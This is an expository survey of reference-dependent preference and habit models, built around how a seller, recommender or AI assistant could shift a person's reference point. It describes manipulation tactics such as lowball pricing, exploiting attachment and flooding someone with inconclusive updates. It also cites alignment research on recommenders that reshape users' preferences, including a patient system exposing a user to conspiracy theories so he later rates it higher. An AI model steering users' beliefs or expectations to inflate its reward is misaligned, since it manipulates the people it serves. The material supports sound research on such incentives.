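# Formal models of reference points and habits when an optimiser controls them

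## What a reference point is, and what it means for someone else to control it

In economics and psychology, a reference point is the standard against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. The textbook theory of choice assumes that people care only about where they end up, such as how much money they have or whether they own a pair of shoes. Models of reference dependence assume that people also care how that compares with what they had before or expected to have. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, trace the idea to the study of gambling. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that people value gains and losses relative to their present wealth, and in 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a similar idea into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk.

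Other people often influence a person's reference point. A shop sets the prices its customers get used to, and a video platform chooses the videos its viewers come to see as normal. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how such a party would choose these inputs to maximise its own objective. Here, "optimiser" means any party that does this, whether a seller, a recommender system or an AI assistant.

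### Gain–loss utility and loss aversion

Suppose an employee expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000. She has more money than before, but Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, argue that she will experience the news as a loss relative to what she expected, and not as a large gain. For a single good, their formula for the utility u of an outcome x, given a reference point r, comes to

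u = v(x) + μ(v(x) − v(r))

The term v(x) is the value of the outcome itself, and it is the only term in the textbook theory. The other term, gain–loss utility, comes from comparing the outcome with the reference point. In its simplest form, the function μ is linear on either side of a kink at zero, with slope η for gains and ηλ for losses. η measures how much the comparison matters relative to the outcome itself, and λ measures how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Loss aversion means λ is above 1.

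Suppose, for illustration, that η = 1, λ = 3, and the value of a salary equals its size in thousands of dollars. The employee who expected 60 and got 50 is 10 short, which lowers her utility by 1 × 3 × 10 = 30, to a total of 50 − 30 = 20. If she had expected 40, the same salary would have been 10 above her expectations, which would have added 10 and brought her total to 60, three times as high. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that, for a given outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier.

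Her choices show less loss aversion than λ = 3 suggests, because v(x) weights gains and losses equally. A dollar above the reference point is worth 1 + η = 2 to her and a dollar below it is worth 1 + ηλ = 4, so losses count twice as much as gains. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, and one of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain. A person with η = 1 and λ = 3 who judges that bet against her present wealth is indifferent, because she has equal chances of gaining and losing 400 units of utility.

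O'Donoghue and Sprenger note that the model reduces to the textbook one if η = 0 or λ = 1. When λ = 1, however, the formula becomes u = (1 + η)v(x) − ηv(r). A person who takes r as given will choose the same x whatever r is, but her utility still falls when r rises. An optimiser that moved her reference point would therefore change how satisfied she felt without changing what she bought. A shop would gain nothing from this, but a system rewarded for satisfaction ratings might gain a lot.

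Loss aversion is also not universal. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (2019) reports experiments in which people with different gain–loss attitudes respond differently to the same treatment, and argues that earlier tests gave inconsistent results partly because they assumed everyone was loss-averse. Because this difference in attitudes can reverse the sign of the model's predictions, an optimiser that assigns one λ to a mixed population may push some people in the wrong direction, even judged by its own objective.

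### Fixed and endogenous reference points

A fixed reference point is one that the modeller supplies from outside the theory. Researchers have used a person's wealth before a bet, the mug an experimenter has just handed her, par on a golf hole, a round-number marathon time, and the price she paid for her house. Each is plausible in its setting, but the theory does not specify which one to use, so a modeller can fit a great many behaviours by choosing a suitable reference point. O'Donoghue and Sprenger call this "a powerful degree of freedom", which they mean partly as a criticism.

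An endogenous reference point is one that the model derives from expectations or past experience, so it doesn't have to be supplied separately. Kőszegi and Rabin's example is a taxi driver who seems to work towards a daily income target. If she generally makes around $200 a day, her target is probably close to $200. If she generally makes $300, it will be $300, and it will be higher on holidays, when she can predict better takings.

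Kőszegi and Rabin derive the reference point from the person's expectations, which must be consistent with what she will then do, a condition they call personal equilibrium. Other models use past experience instead, for instance through a habit stock, a running total of past consumption that decays over time. O'Donoghue and Sprenger leave habit models out of their survey because those models are not written in terms of gains and losses. The two families still belong together in a study of optimisers, because in both, something that happens to the person before she chooses changes what the choice is worth to her. An optimiser could not change the choice's value in this way if the reference point were fixed.

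### Adding the second party

Car dealers sometimes "throw a lowball". The dealer promises a very low price, lets the buyer get used to expecting to own the car, and then tries to raise the price. By then, going without the car would feel like a loss, so she may agree to a price she would have refused at the start. Kőszegi and Rabin mention the trick in a footnote and attribute it to what they call the attachment effect.

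The general interaction has the same structure. In each period t:

1. The optimiser chooses an input s_t, such as a price, a promise, a list of videos or an amount of help.
2. The reference point updates from r_{t−1} to r_t in response.
3. The person acts, choosing what is best for her given r_t.
4. The optimiser collects its payoff, and the next period starts from r_t.

The update in step 2 may take time. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the reference point is what the person expected in the recent past, not her current belief. Someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 is not coming will revise her belief at once, but five minutes later she will still count the missing money as a loss. On that view, the dealer has to make his promise early enough for it to change the reference point.

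Some models put the steps in a different order. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), the recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and her internal state changes only afterwards. The change can therefore affect tomorrow's choice but not today's. The order determines whether an optimiser that counts only today's payoff can profit from the change.

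*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general version. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. It then lets the person's way of scoring outcomes depend on her "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects her evaluations, which can include a reference point. The system's actions can change both the world and this cognitive state.

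Reference points also drift on their own, so a claim that the optimiser moved one needs a baseline. The 2024 paper uses inaction as the baseline, so a system influences a person if her evaluations evolve differently than they would have if it had done nothing. The 2022 paper approximates the absence of a recommender with a recommender that shows items at random. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for limiting how far and how fast AI systems may shift preferences, compares each policy with a baseline policy and adds that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. A shop may have no natural way to do nothing, since it has to post some price, so the modeller must pick a benchmark such as a constant price.

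### What the modeller has to decide

Every model of this kind also makes assumptions, stated or unstated, about how the reference point moves, how much the person foresees, what the optimiser maximises, how patient it is, and whether it can commit to a policy.

Consider a free trial. A service is worth 10 a month to a customer, she gets it free for one month, and then it ends with no option to buy. Keep η = 1 and λ = 3, and suppose her reference point is whatever she had the month before. In the first month she gains 10 over a reference point of zero, so her utility is 10 + 10 = 20. In the second she has nothing and compares it with 10, so her utility is −30. Over the two months the gift has cost her 10. Now suppose instead that her reference point is what she expects, and that she saw both the trial and its end coming. Each month then matches her reference point, there are no gains or losses,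 and the trial is worth 10. The rule for how r moves has changed the sign of the answer. (These numbers are again an illustration.)

Under the first rule, whether she accepts depends on whether she foresees how present choices will change her later tastes. A sophisticated person does, so she anticipates the −30 and declines. A naive person expects to feel in the second month as she did before the trial, so she counts a gain of 20 and no loss, and accepts. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that their consumer correctly predicts both the prices she will face and her own reaction to them, but they concede near the end of the paper that people may underestimate how quickly they adapt to gains and losses. This matters a lot for anyone modelling an optimiser, because a naive person cannot guard against a change she does not expect.

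The optimiser's objective determines whether it gains by raising or lowering the reference point. The employee on $50,000 is more satisfied if she expected $40,000, so an optimiser rewarded for her satisfaction gains by lowering her expectations. A car dealer, who earns from the sale, wants the buyer to expect to own the car. "Satisfaction" is itself ambiguous when the reference point moves. Carroll and colleagues distinguish several objectives, including one that scores each moment by the person's evaluations at that moment and one that scores every moment by her initial evaluations. These two can recommend opposite policies for the same person, so saying only that a system "maximises the user's utility" does not specify its objective.

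The discount factor β measures how patient the optimiser is. It is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A myopic optimiser (β = 0) maximises only the current period's payoff, while a patient one (β > 0) also counts later payoffs. Some papers instead measure patience by a horizon, the number of periods over which the optimiser adds up its payoff. A myopic optimiser has a horizon of one.

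Commitment means that the optimiser can bind itself to a future policy. Without commitment, it picks whatever is best at each date, given the reference point it then faces. The distinction matters when the person looks ahead. A shop might like customers to believe that it will never raise prices on people who have become attached to its product, but once they are attached, it will be tempted to do so. If the shop cannot bind itself, a sophisticated customer will expect the increase and be warier from the start. A naive customer may not expect it, and then the shop has less to gain from binding itself.

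### Moving a reference point with and without a reason to

*Constructive Alignment* gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and may therefore show more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content. It picks the best clip available now, and its objective does not include viewers' future tastes. But if viewers get used to the pace, their reference point moves as a by-product.

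*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains that a myopic learner has no incentive to cause such a shift, because any benefit would come in future performance, which its objective does not count. The paper adds that lacking an incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A myopic optimiser may therefore move the reference point a long way in whatever direction today's best action pushes it, even if this reduces its own later payoffs. Clickbait, the usual example, gets the click today but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations.

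Carroll and colleagues appear to disagree with Krueger and colleagues about clickbait, concluding that even a one-period optimiser can have an incentive to influence people. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define an incentive. For Carroll and colleagues, an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's evaluations evolve. Clickbait meets that test even though the system gains nothing from the person's loss of trust. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive exists to the extent that the behaviour improves performance.

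An exception arises, however, when the reference point updates within the same period, before the person acts, because the shift then benefits the optimiser immediately. A dealer who cares only about this afternoon still has a reason to quote a lowball price. Whether a myopic optimiser has a reason to shift the reference point therefore depends on how long a period is and whether the update falls inside it.

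A patient optimiser may accept a low score now to change a person into someone who will give higher scores later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, converting him is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps. With a discount factor of β per step and a score of zero for doing nothing, endless exposure is worth −100 + 100β/(1 − β), which is positive once β exceeds one half, whereas at β = 0 the system leaves Bob alone.

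A patient optimiser takes into account the future effects of shifting a reference point. Whether those effects make the shift more or less attractive depends on how the reference point moves and what the optimiser earns. Clickbait, for example, hurts the optimiser in the long run, so one that counts later periods will avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

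It can also be hard to know how patient a trained system is. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and they built small tests to see when learners start acting on hidden incentives. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self with the discount factor β set to zero. A myopic agent should defect every round, because cooperating benefits it only later. Ordinary training methods mostly produced that behaviour. When the researchers added an outer loop that compared several learners over longer periods and copied the more successful ones, agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although the reward was the same and β was still nominally zero.

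## Building the model with expectations as the reference point

To get predictions from the idea that recent expectations set the reference point, Kőszegi and Rabin had to specify what a person compares with what and which expectations she can hold.

### Comparing an outcome with what she expected

A purchase changes two things at once, because the buyer gains a good and gives up money. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she judges each separately. If she buys a good worth v at price p, having expected neither to own it nor to pay, she feels a gain of v and a loss of p. Her utility is

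v − p + ηv − ηλp

Suppose v = 100 and p = 60, with η = 1 and λ = 3 as before. The good is worth 40 more to her than it costs. But the unexpected good adds 100 and the unexpected spending subtracts 180, so her total is 40 + 100 − 180 = −40 and she doesn't buy. If she netted the good against the money first, she would feel a single gain of 40 and buy.

The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on how the modeller divides outcomes into dimensions, which the theory does not specify. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the problem with two brands of premium orange juice that a person can barely tell apart. She expected six ounces of one brand, and someone offers her eight ounces of the other instead. If each brand is its own dimension and an ounce is worth 1, the swap lowers her utility by 6 + 18 and raises it by 8 + 8, so she refuses, which is absurd. They propose that the dimensions should be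 experiences that people find psychologically distinct, and they admit that identifying these sometimes takes judgement.

Often she is not sure what will happen, so her reference point is itself a probability distribution. Kőszegi and Rabin have her compare the actual outcome with every outcome she thought possible, weighted by its probability. If F is the distribution of outcomes she faces and G the distribution she expected, her expected utility is

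U(F | G) = ∬ u(c | r) dG(r) dF(c)

Suppose she expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50. This is a gain of 50 compared with $0 and a loss of 50 compared with $100, and each comparison gets half the weight. Her utility is 50 + 25 − 75 = 0. If she had been certain of getting $50, her utility would have been 50.

Disappointment outweighs relief in this model because λ is above 1. In 2006 Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no evidence on whether this is true of real people. They later defended the assumption indirectly, arguing that if relief outweighed disappointment, people would seek risks so that they could enjoy escaping the bad outcomes.

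### Personal equilibrium

Because a lower reference point makes any given outcome feel better, someone who could believe whatever she liked would always expect the worst. Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by requiring her expectations to be correct, including her expectations about her own behaviour. To test a plan:

1. List the situations she might face, such as the possible prices, and the probability of each.
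2. Write down what she plans to do in each situation.
3. Combine the plan with the probabilities. The resulting distribution of outcomes is what she should expect, so it becomes her reference point G.
4. Check each situation in turn. With G as her reference point, she must not prefer any other available action to the one she planned.

A plan that passes is a personal equilibrium. In step 4 she treats G as fixed, because she formed those expectations in the past and can no longer change them. In the lecture notes *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, Sarver (2024) stresses that personal equilibrium is a constraint, not a description of the best plan. It identifies the plans she would follow through on. When several plans pass, the preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest expected utility in advance, U(G | G).

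The simplest case is a good whose price she knows for certain. Suppose she plans to buy. If she follows through, there are no surprises and her utility is v − p. If she backs out, she loses a good she expected and keeps money she expected to spend, which gives −ηλv + ηp. Following through is at least as good when

p ≤ (1 + ηλ)v / (1 + η)

Now suppose she plans not to buy. Sticking to the plan gives 0, and buying gives v − p + ηv − ηλp. She sticks to it when

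p ≥ (1 + η)v / (1 + ηλ)

With η = 1 and λ = 3, planning to buy is an equilibrium at any price up to 2v, and planning not to buy is one at any price from 0.5v upwards, so both are equilibria between 0.5v and 2v. Planning to buy gives her v − p and planning not to buy gives her 0, so she prefers to buy when p is below v, as the textbook consumer does, and the two plans tie when p equals v. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, whenever nothing is uncertain, a person who always picks her preferred plan behaves as if she had no loss aversion.

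### Why several equilibria give an outside party an opening

Suppose the good is worth 100 to her and costs 150. Her utility depends on what she expected and what she then does:

| | She buys | She does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to buy | −50 | −150 |
| She expected not to buy | −400 | 0 |

If she expected to buy, she buys, although she would have been 50 better off if she had never planned to. A seller who can influence her plan can therefore charge up to 200 for something worth 100 to her. He doesn't have to lie, since she correctly foresees both the price and the purchase. At a price of 60, if she expects not to buy, she passes up a deal that would have left her 40 better off, which might suit a rival seller.

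How sure must she be? If she expected to buy with probability q, she is indifferent between buying and not buying when

q = [(1 + ηλ)p − (1 + η)v] / [η(λ − 1)(p + v)]

Kőszegi and Rabin give this formula (with v set to 1) for a third equilibrium, in which she buys with probability q, and they call that equilibrium unstable. For an outside party, q is a tipping point. The higher the price, the more firmly the seller has to establish the expectation that she will buy. With the same parameters, she buys at 150 only if she was more than 80% sure that she would, at 100 only if she was more than 50% sure, and at 60 only if she was more than 12.5% sure.

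The preferred equilibrium rules this out, because a person who can choose among her plans will never plan to pay 150 for something worth 100. Kőszegi and Rabin justify using this equilibrium by saying that she is free to make any plan she will carry out. That is a strong assumption when someone else is trying to influence her expectations, and in 2009 they wrote that it is probably too strong in many circumstances. Multiple equilibria also arise when the same preferences are applied to investing. *Reference Dependence and Market Participation* (Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues, 2018) found two personal equilibria when a risky asset's return is widely dispersed relative to its potential gains. The person holds some of the risky asset in one equilibrium and only the safe asset in the other.

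Kőszegi and Rabin show that when the price is uncertain enough, there is only one personal equilibrium. The modeller then knows which plan to predict, but a seller can still use random prices to exploit the attachment effect, even when the buyer's expectations are correct.

The assumption that she predicts everything correctly also attracts criticism, and Kőszegi and Rabin themselves call it extreme. They defend it as a disciplined first pass, and point out that their utility function works with any other theory of how expectations form. The lowball, for instance, requires a buyer who is wrong about the price. Sarver works out how far a seller can push her. If she was certain of paying a price p_L of at most v, and the price turns out to be higher, she still buys up to

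v + p_L · η(λ − 1) / (1 + ηλ)

For a good worth 100 that she expected to get for 100, the limit is 150. This is less than the 200 she might pay if she had expected to pay 200, because she counts every dollar above the promised price as a loss.

The modeller must also decide when the shopper began thinking about the purchase, since only expectations formed after that moment count towards the reference point. If she has been considering the shoes for weeks, she enters the shop with expectations about a range of prices. If she first thinks of buying them when she sees them in the window with the price on display, her expectations include only that price.

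### When the choice itself sets the reference point

So far, her reference point has been fixed by the time she acts. But people often commit to something long before they learn how it turns out, so they have time to get used to their choice. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) introduced the choice-acclimating personal equilibrium for such cases. The person picks the option F with the highest U(F | F), so each option serves as its own reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin consider this appropriate for most insurance, where the outcome arrives long after the decision. The original version suits choices made shortly before the outcome, such as insurance on a rented car or a pair of skis.

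A person faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If the decision takes her by surprise and she expected to pay nothing, insuring gives a utility of −55 − 165 = −220 and the gamble gives −200, so she declines the insurance. If she expected to pay the $55, the premium no longer feels like a loss. Insuring then gives −55 and the gamble gives −90, so she insures.

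If the premium rises to $80, she will back out at the last minute even if she planned to insure, because the gamble then gives her a utility of −40 and insuring gives −80. She cannot hold a plan she knows she will abandon, so the only equilibrium is to go uninsured, and with that expectation her utility is −100. If she can commit early, she compares −80 with −100 and insures. With these parameters, a seller can charge at most about $67 if she decides at the last minute, but up to $100, the full possible loss, if she commits far enough in advance.

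By this measure, committing early at $80 makes her 20 better off, although in money alone she pays $80 to avoid an average loss of $50. Kőszegi and Rabin hesitate to draw such welfare conclusions because people who underestimate how fast they adapt put too much weight on gains and losses when they decide.

Choice acclimation has a stranger consequence as well. Offer her a free ticket that pays g with probability q and nothing otherwise. Its value to her is

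qg[1 − (1 − q)η(λ − 1)]

With η = 1 and λ = 3, this is negative whenever q is below one half. A 10% chance of $100 is worth −$8, so she would pay to avoid being given the ticket. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is less odd than it looks. They cite the suggestion that a small chance of release can make a prisoner's life worse, and an experiment in which people valued a gamble below its worst possible outcome. They add that people may not foresee how much more disappointed hoping will make them, in which case they would take the ticket. Sarver shows that with η = 1 the problem does not arise if λ is at most 2.

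It isn't always clear which version to use, because the theory does not specify how long new expectations take to become the reference point. This hardly matters when nothing is uncertain. A choice-acclimating buyer who faces a known price p also buys when p is at most v.

A more awkward problem for both versions is that their predictions depend on which risks she has in mind. In one of Kőszegi and Rabin's numerical examples, a person choosing shortly before the outcome would pay $48 to get rid of an even chance of winning or losing $100. If she also faces an unavoidable risk of about the same size, she would pay about $9, and if that other risk is ten times larger, less than a dollar. Most people face much larger risks than these in their jobs and houses. If they considered them all, loss aversion would barely affect their small decisions. The model therefore relies on people considering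 risks one at a time. Psychologists have found that people often do, but Kőszegi and Rabin concede that little is known about when.

### Disappointment aversion

The idea that people judge a gamble's outcome against the gamble itself is older than choice acclimation. David Bell in 1985, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1986, and Faruk Gul in 1991 proposed models in which a person is disappointed when the result falls short of what her chosen gamble led her to expect. Each model represents that expectation as a single number. In Gul's model, that number is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount she would accept in place of the gamble.

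Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, and a decision-maker deducts from its average any expected shortfall below its certainty equivalent c. Then c = 50 − ½c, so c is about 33. Because c appears on both sides, the model defines the value of a gamble only implicitly. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) gives a direct formula. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) derives others from new axioms that refer explicitly to disappointment.

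The model in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul, 1991) is attractive because it adds only one parameter to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, and still accommodates the Allais paradox. In this paradox, people's preference between two gambles reverses when the same change is made to both.

Kőszegi and Rabin's model differs from these models in two ways. First, its reference point is the whole distribution of expected outcomes, so a person accepts a risk more readily if she was already expecting risk. In the older models, two gambles with the same certainty equivalent produce the same attitude to risk. Second, it allows for surprise. In disappointment models, the reference point forms after the choice, so she is just as keen to insure against a loss she has only now learned of as against one she has long expected. The second difference is the important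 one for the study of optimisers, because if the chosen gamble alone sets the reference point, an earlier promise has no effect, and an outside party can influence her only through the options it offers.

### Can anyone observe the reference point?

Expectations can't be observed directly, so some economists suspect that these models succeed because the modeller can adjust a hidden variable at will. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, examined what Kőszegi and Rabin's theory implies for choices alone, in static problems without risk. Lecture notes from Columbia University point out a related difficulty. Under personal equilibrium, the available options determine the reference point, so an experimenter cannot change one while holding the other fixed.

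Kőszegi and Rabin reply with a procedure for recovering the whole utility function from choices:

1. Offer her gambles that pay out much later but whose result she learns at once. The result enters her reference point before the money arrives, so these choices reveal the ordinary value of money to her.
2. Have her commit early to either a sure amount or an even gamble whose result she learns later. The sure amount she accepts reveals how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases.
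3. Tell her she will almost certainly receive a fixed sum, then surprise her with a gamble. The odds she demands reveal the ratio of the pain to the pleasure, and together with step 2 this gives the size of each.

The surprise in step 3 keeps her expectations fixed while the options change. Once the function is known, nothing else in the theory can be adjusted to fit decisions about money. But the procedure assumes that the experimenter knows what she expected and how quickly she adapts, so it is a better answer to the charge that the theory is empty than to the practical worry.

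Sarver's notes report another limit, due to Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Collin Raymond. Unless a choice-acclimating person turns down things like the free ticket, her choices among money gambles exactly match those of someone who feels no gains or losses but misjudges probabilities in a particular way. An assistant trying to help these two people would need to treat them very differently.

### A reference point that comes out of maximisation

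Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, drops expectations altogether. The theory splits the possible outcomes at a candidate reference point, gives the gains and the losses separate value functions v_g and v_ℓ, and selects the reference point that maximises

v_g(z) − (1/λ) v_ℓ(y)

where z is an outcome on the gain side and y one on the loss side. At the maximum, λ = v_ℓ′(y) / v_g′(z). If an extra dollar is worth twice as much at y as at z, λ is 2. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model λ is a fixed trait of the person, whereas here it changes with the outcomes at stake. It also plays a different role, because it divides the loss term instead of multiplying it. A larger λ therefore shrinks the penalty on losses.

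The shrinking penalty addresses a problem that Rabin identified in the textbook theory. Under a common form of the utility function, if the theory explains why a millionaire rejects an even chance of losing $500 or winning $550, it also implies that she would reject an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $100 trillion. Charles-Cadogan avoids this implication because the penalty falls as the range of outcomes widens. Kőszegi and Rabin avoid it by letting ordinary utility dominate when the stakes are large.

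The paper derives loss aversion from the shape of the value functions, but the derivation relies mainly on one of its six axioms, which states that the penalty falls as outcomes spread out. The paper acknowledges that this axiom doesn't follow from diminishing marginal utility alone. The paper's uniqueness result applies only within a restricted class of models. If the theory is right, an optimiser could shift the reference point by changing the range of outcomes on offer, but a promise that left the range unchanged would not shift it.

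### When news itself is felt as a gain or loss

In the models of 2006 and 2007, a person feels gains and losses only when the outcome arrives. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, let her feel them as soon as her beliefs change. Her utility in each period is the ordinary value of what she consumes plus gain–loss utility from changes in her beliefs about present and future consumption. News about the present has a weight of 1, and news about the future a weight γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 restores the earlier assumption.

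They also changed how she compares her new beliefs with her old ones. She now compares the worst outcomes in each, then the next worst, and so on up to the best. Their example is someone who thinks she has an even chance of spending 0 or 100 minutes with Johnny Depp. If that becomes an even chance of 20 or 120 minutes, she feels a gain of 20 minutes. Under the 2006 rule, which compares every new outcome with every old one, she would have mixed feelings even if she had learned nothing.

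Suppose she will get either 0 or 1 next period, with equal chances, and can do nothing about it. She may receive an early signal that is correct with probability q. Kőszegi and Rabin show that the signal raises her expected utility only if

γ < 2(q − ½)

With η = 1, λ = 3 and γ = ½, her expected gain–loss utility without a signal is −0.5. A perfect signal raises it to −0.25, because bad news hurts less when the outcome is further away. A signal that is right 75% of the time leaves it at −0.5. One that is right 60% of the time lowers it to −0.53, because it raises or lowers her hopes now but leaves most of the uncertainty for later.

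A party that controls only the flow of information can therefore make her worse off without changing what she finally gets, for example by sending her many accurate but inconclusive updates. The evidence is indirect. In experiments, people bet less on a lottery when they saw the result of every round than when they saw results in batches of three, and a follow-up study traced most of the difference to the frequency of feedback.

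The same preferences affect how she spends over time. Suppose she plans to divide her money equally between two periods but is tempted to spend a dollar of the second period's money in the first. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the gain from spending the extra dollar now is 1 + η = 2, and the loss from cutting her planned future spending is 1 + γηλ = 1 + 3γ. She keeps to the plan if γ is at least one third. At γ = ½, for example, the loss is 2.5, which exceeds the gain of 2.

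Now suppose that she was very unsure how much money she would have and has just found out that it is the middle amount. She had already allowed for spending more or less than this in either period, so spending more now and less later no longer feels like a pure gain followed by a pure loss. The benefit of spending more now rises to 3 and the harm from spending less later falls to 2, so she overspends. If she had known the amount in advance, she would not have overspent, whatever it was. An outside party could therefore increase her early spending by making her income harder to predict. But uncertainty that will only be resolved later makes her save more.

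Kőszegi and Rabin list several weaknesses of their model. If a person learns that she will have one more apple 100 periods from now and one fewer 101 periods from now, in the model she feels a loss and a separate gain that does not make up for it, though she would probably feel nothing. If she underestimates how she will adapt, predictions that rely on her managing her own expectations become weaker.

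Kőszegi and Rabin compare their model with older habit models, in which past consumption sets the reference point. In their model, spending more today lowers a consumer's reference point for tomorrow because she expects to have less left, whereas in habit models it raises the reference point because she gets used to having more. They regard habit formation as realistic but leave it out, so their model does not predict the preference for steadily rising consumption that surveys have found.

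## Building the model with past experience as the reference point

A habit model requires a rule for how past experience accumulates and a utility function that depends on the accumulated experience.

### Two laws of motion

An adaptive reference point is a weighted average of past outcomes. Each period, the person keeps a share α of her old reference point and takes the rest from her latest outcome x:

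r_{t+1} = αr_t + (1 − α)x_t

Suppose α = 0.5 and someone whose income has long been 50 earns 60 from now on. Her reference point rises from 50 to 55, then to 57.5, and so on towards 60. With the same gain–loss utility as before (η = 1, λ = 3), her utility is 70 in the first period, 65 in the second and 62.5 in the third, and it settles at 60. If her income later drops back to 50, her utility falls to 20 and then recovers through 35 and 42.5 towards 50. The temporary pleasure of the rise adds up to 20, and the temporary pain of the fall adds up to 60. At α = 0.9 she would adapt more slowly, and the totals would be 100 and 300.

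A habit stock loses a fraction δ each period and gains whatever the person consumes, c:

S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + c_t

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, based their model of addiction on a continuous-time version of this stock. Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, add relapses, which suddenly increase the stock and become more likely as the stock grows.

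When α = 1 − δ, the adaptive reference point and the habit stock move together and differ only in scale. If someone consumes 10 every period, her reference point settles at 10 and her habit stock at 10/δ, which is 50 when δ = 0.2. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) uses the averaging law and calls the result a habit stock.

The more important difference is in the utility functions that usually go with them. In the gain–loss formula, a person who has fully adapted to an outcome gets its ordinary value v(x). In most habit models, her enjoyment stays lower for as long as she keeps the habit.

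### How a habit can lower enjoyment and raise demand

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a good gives utility √(c − 0.5S) and δ = 1, so S is last period's consumption. The table compares a newcomer, whose S is zero, with someone used to consuming 10. Marginal utility is the value of a little more of the good.

| | Newcomer | Habituated to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from consuming 10 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
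| Marginal utility at 10 | 0.158 | 0.224 |
| Utility if consumption falls to 6 | 2.45 | 1 |

A person who is used to a good enjoys the same amount of it less, but she would pay more for an extra unit and suffers more from a cut. Her greater willingness to pay is therefore not evidence that the good has made her better off. *Healthy Habits* (Rabin, 2011) similarly describes harmful habits as consumption that lowers later wellbeing while making the person want the product more.

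Suppose each unit costs her 0.2 in utility, because she gives up other things to pay for it. If she ignores the future, she buys until one more unit is worth 0.2 to her, which gives c = 0.5S + 6.25. As a newcomer she buys 6.25 units and gets 2.5 in utility from them, for a net gain of 1.25 after paying. Next period she buys about 9.4, then about 10.9, and eventually 12.5, which doubles a seller's revenue from her. She still gets 2.5 from the good, but she now pays 2.5 for it, so her net gain is zero.

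Habits can also be good for people. Rabin's example is exercise, which may be very unpleasant at first and become less so the more a person does it. Her stock of past exercise then raises both her wellbeing and her demand for it.

### Subtractive and ratio habits

The square-root function is a subtractive habit, because it deducts part of the stock from consumption. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, Robert Pollak in 1970, George Constantinides in 1990, and John Campbell and John Cochrane in 1999 all used this form. Andrew Abel used a ratio instead:

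u = (c/S^k)^(1−σ) / (1 − σ)

Here k measures how much the habit matters, and σ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. When k = 1, her happiness depends only on the ratio of consumption to habit, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

A larger stock lowers utility in the ratio model too, but it raises marginal utility only if σ is above 1. With σ = 0.5, k = 1 and consumption of 10, raising the stock from 5 to 10 lowers the consumer's utility from 2.83 to 2 and her marginal utility from 0.141 to 0.1, so the habit makes her want less of the good. A modeller who chose this formula for convenience could conclude that a seller loses demand by building up a habit, although the subtractive formula implies the opposite.

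The two forms also differ in how they treat risk. With a subtractive habit X, Cochrane, in *The Habit Habit*, gives relative risk aversion, a measure of how much a person dislikes gambling a given percentage of her consumption, as

σ · C / (C − X)

(Cochrane writes γ where this report writes σ.) In the square-root illustration, σ is 0.5 and X is half the stock. The person habituated to 10 has a risk aversion of 1 when she consumes 10 and 3 when her consumption falls to 6, while a newcomer's stays at 0.5. In the ratio model, risk aversion is always σ. The subtractive formula is also undefined when consumption falls below X, which is why Cochrane calls X a subsistence point as well as a habit. An optimiser's model that allows large cuts in consumption would need another rule for consumption below X.

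### Own past and other people's

An internal habit comes from the person's own past consumption, and an external habit from what other people consume. *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Abel, 1990) covers both with one utility function. In the external version, people compare their consumption with the population's average in the previous period. For some parameter values, both versions produce a gap between the returns on shares and on safe assets as large as the historical gap in the United States.

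*By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999) adds a slow-moving external habit to a standard utility function. In a recession, consumption falls towards the habit, risk aversion rises, and investors demand a higher return for holding shares.

With an external habit, a person's consumption today doesn't change her own standard tomorrow, so she has no reason to consume less now to keep that standard low, and foresight about her tastes does not affect her choices. An outside party could shift an external habit by changing what she sees of other people's lives, but to shift an internal one it has to change what she herself consumes.

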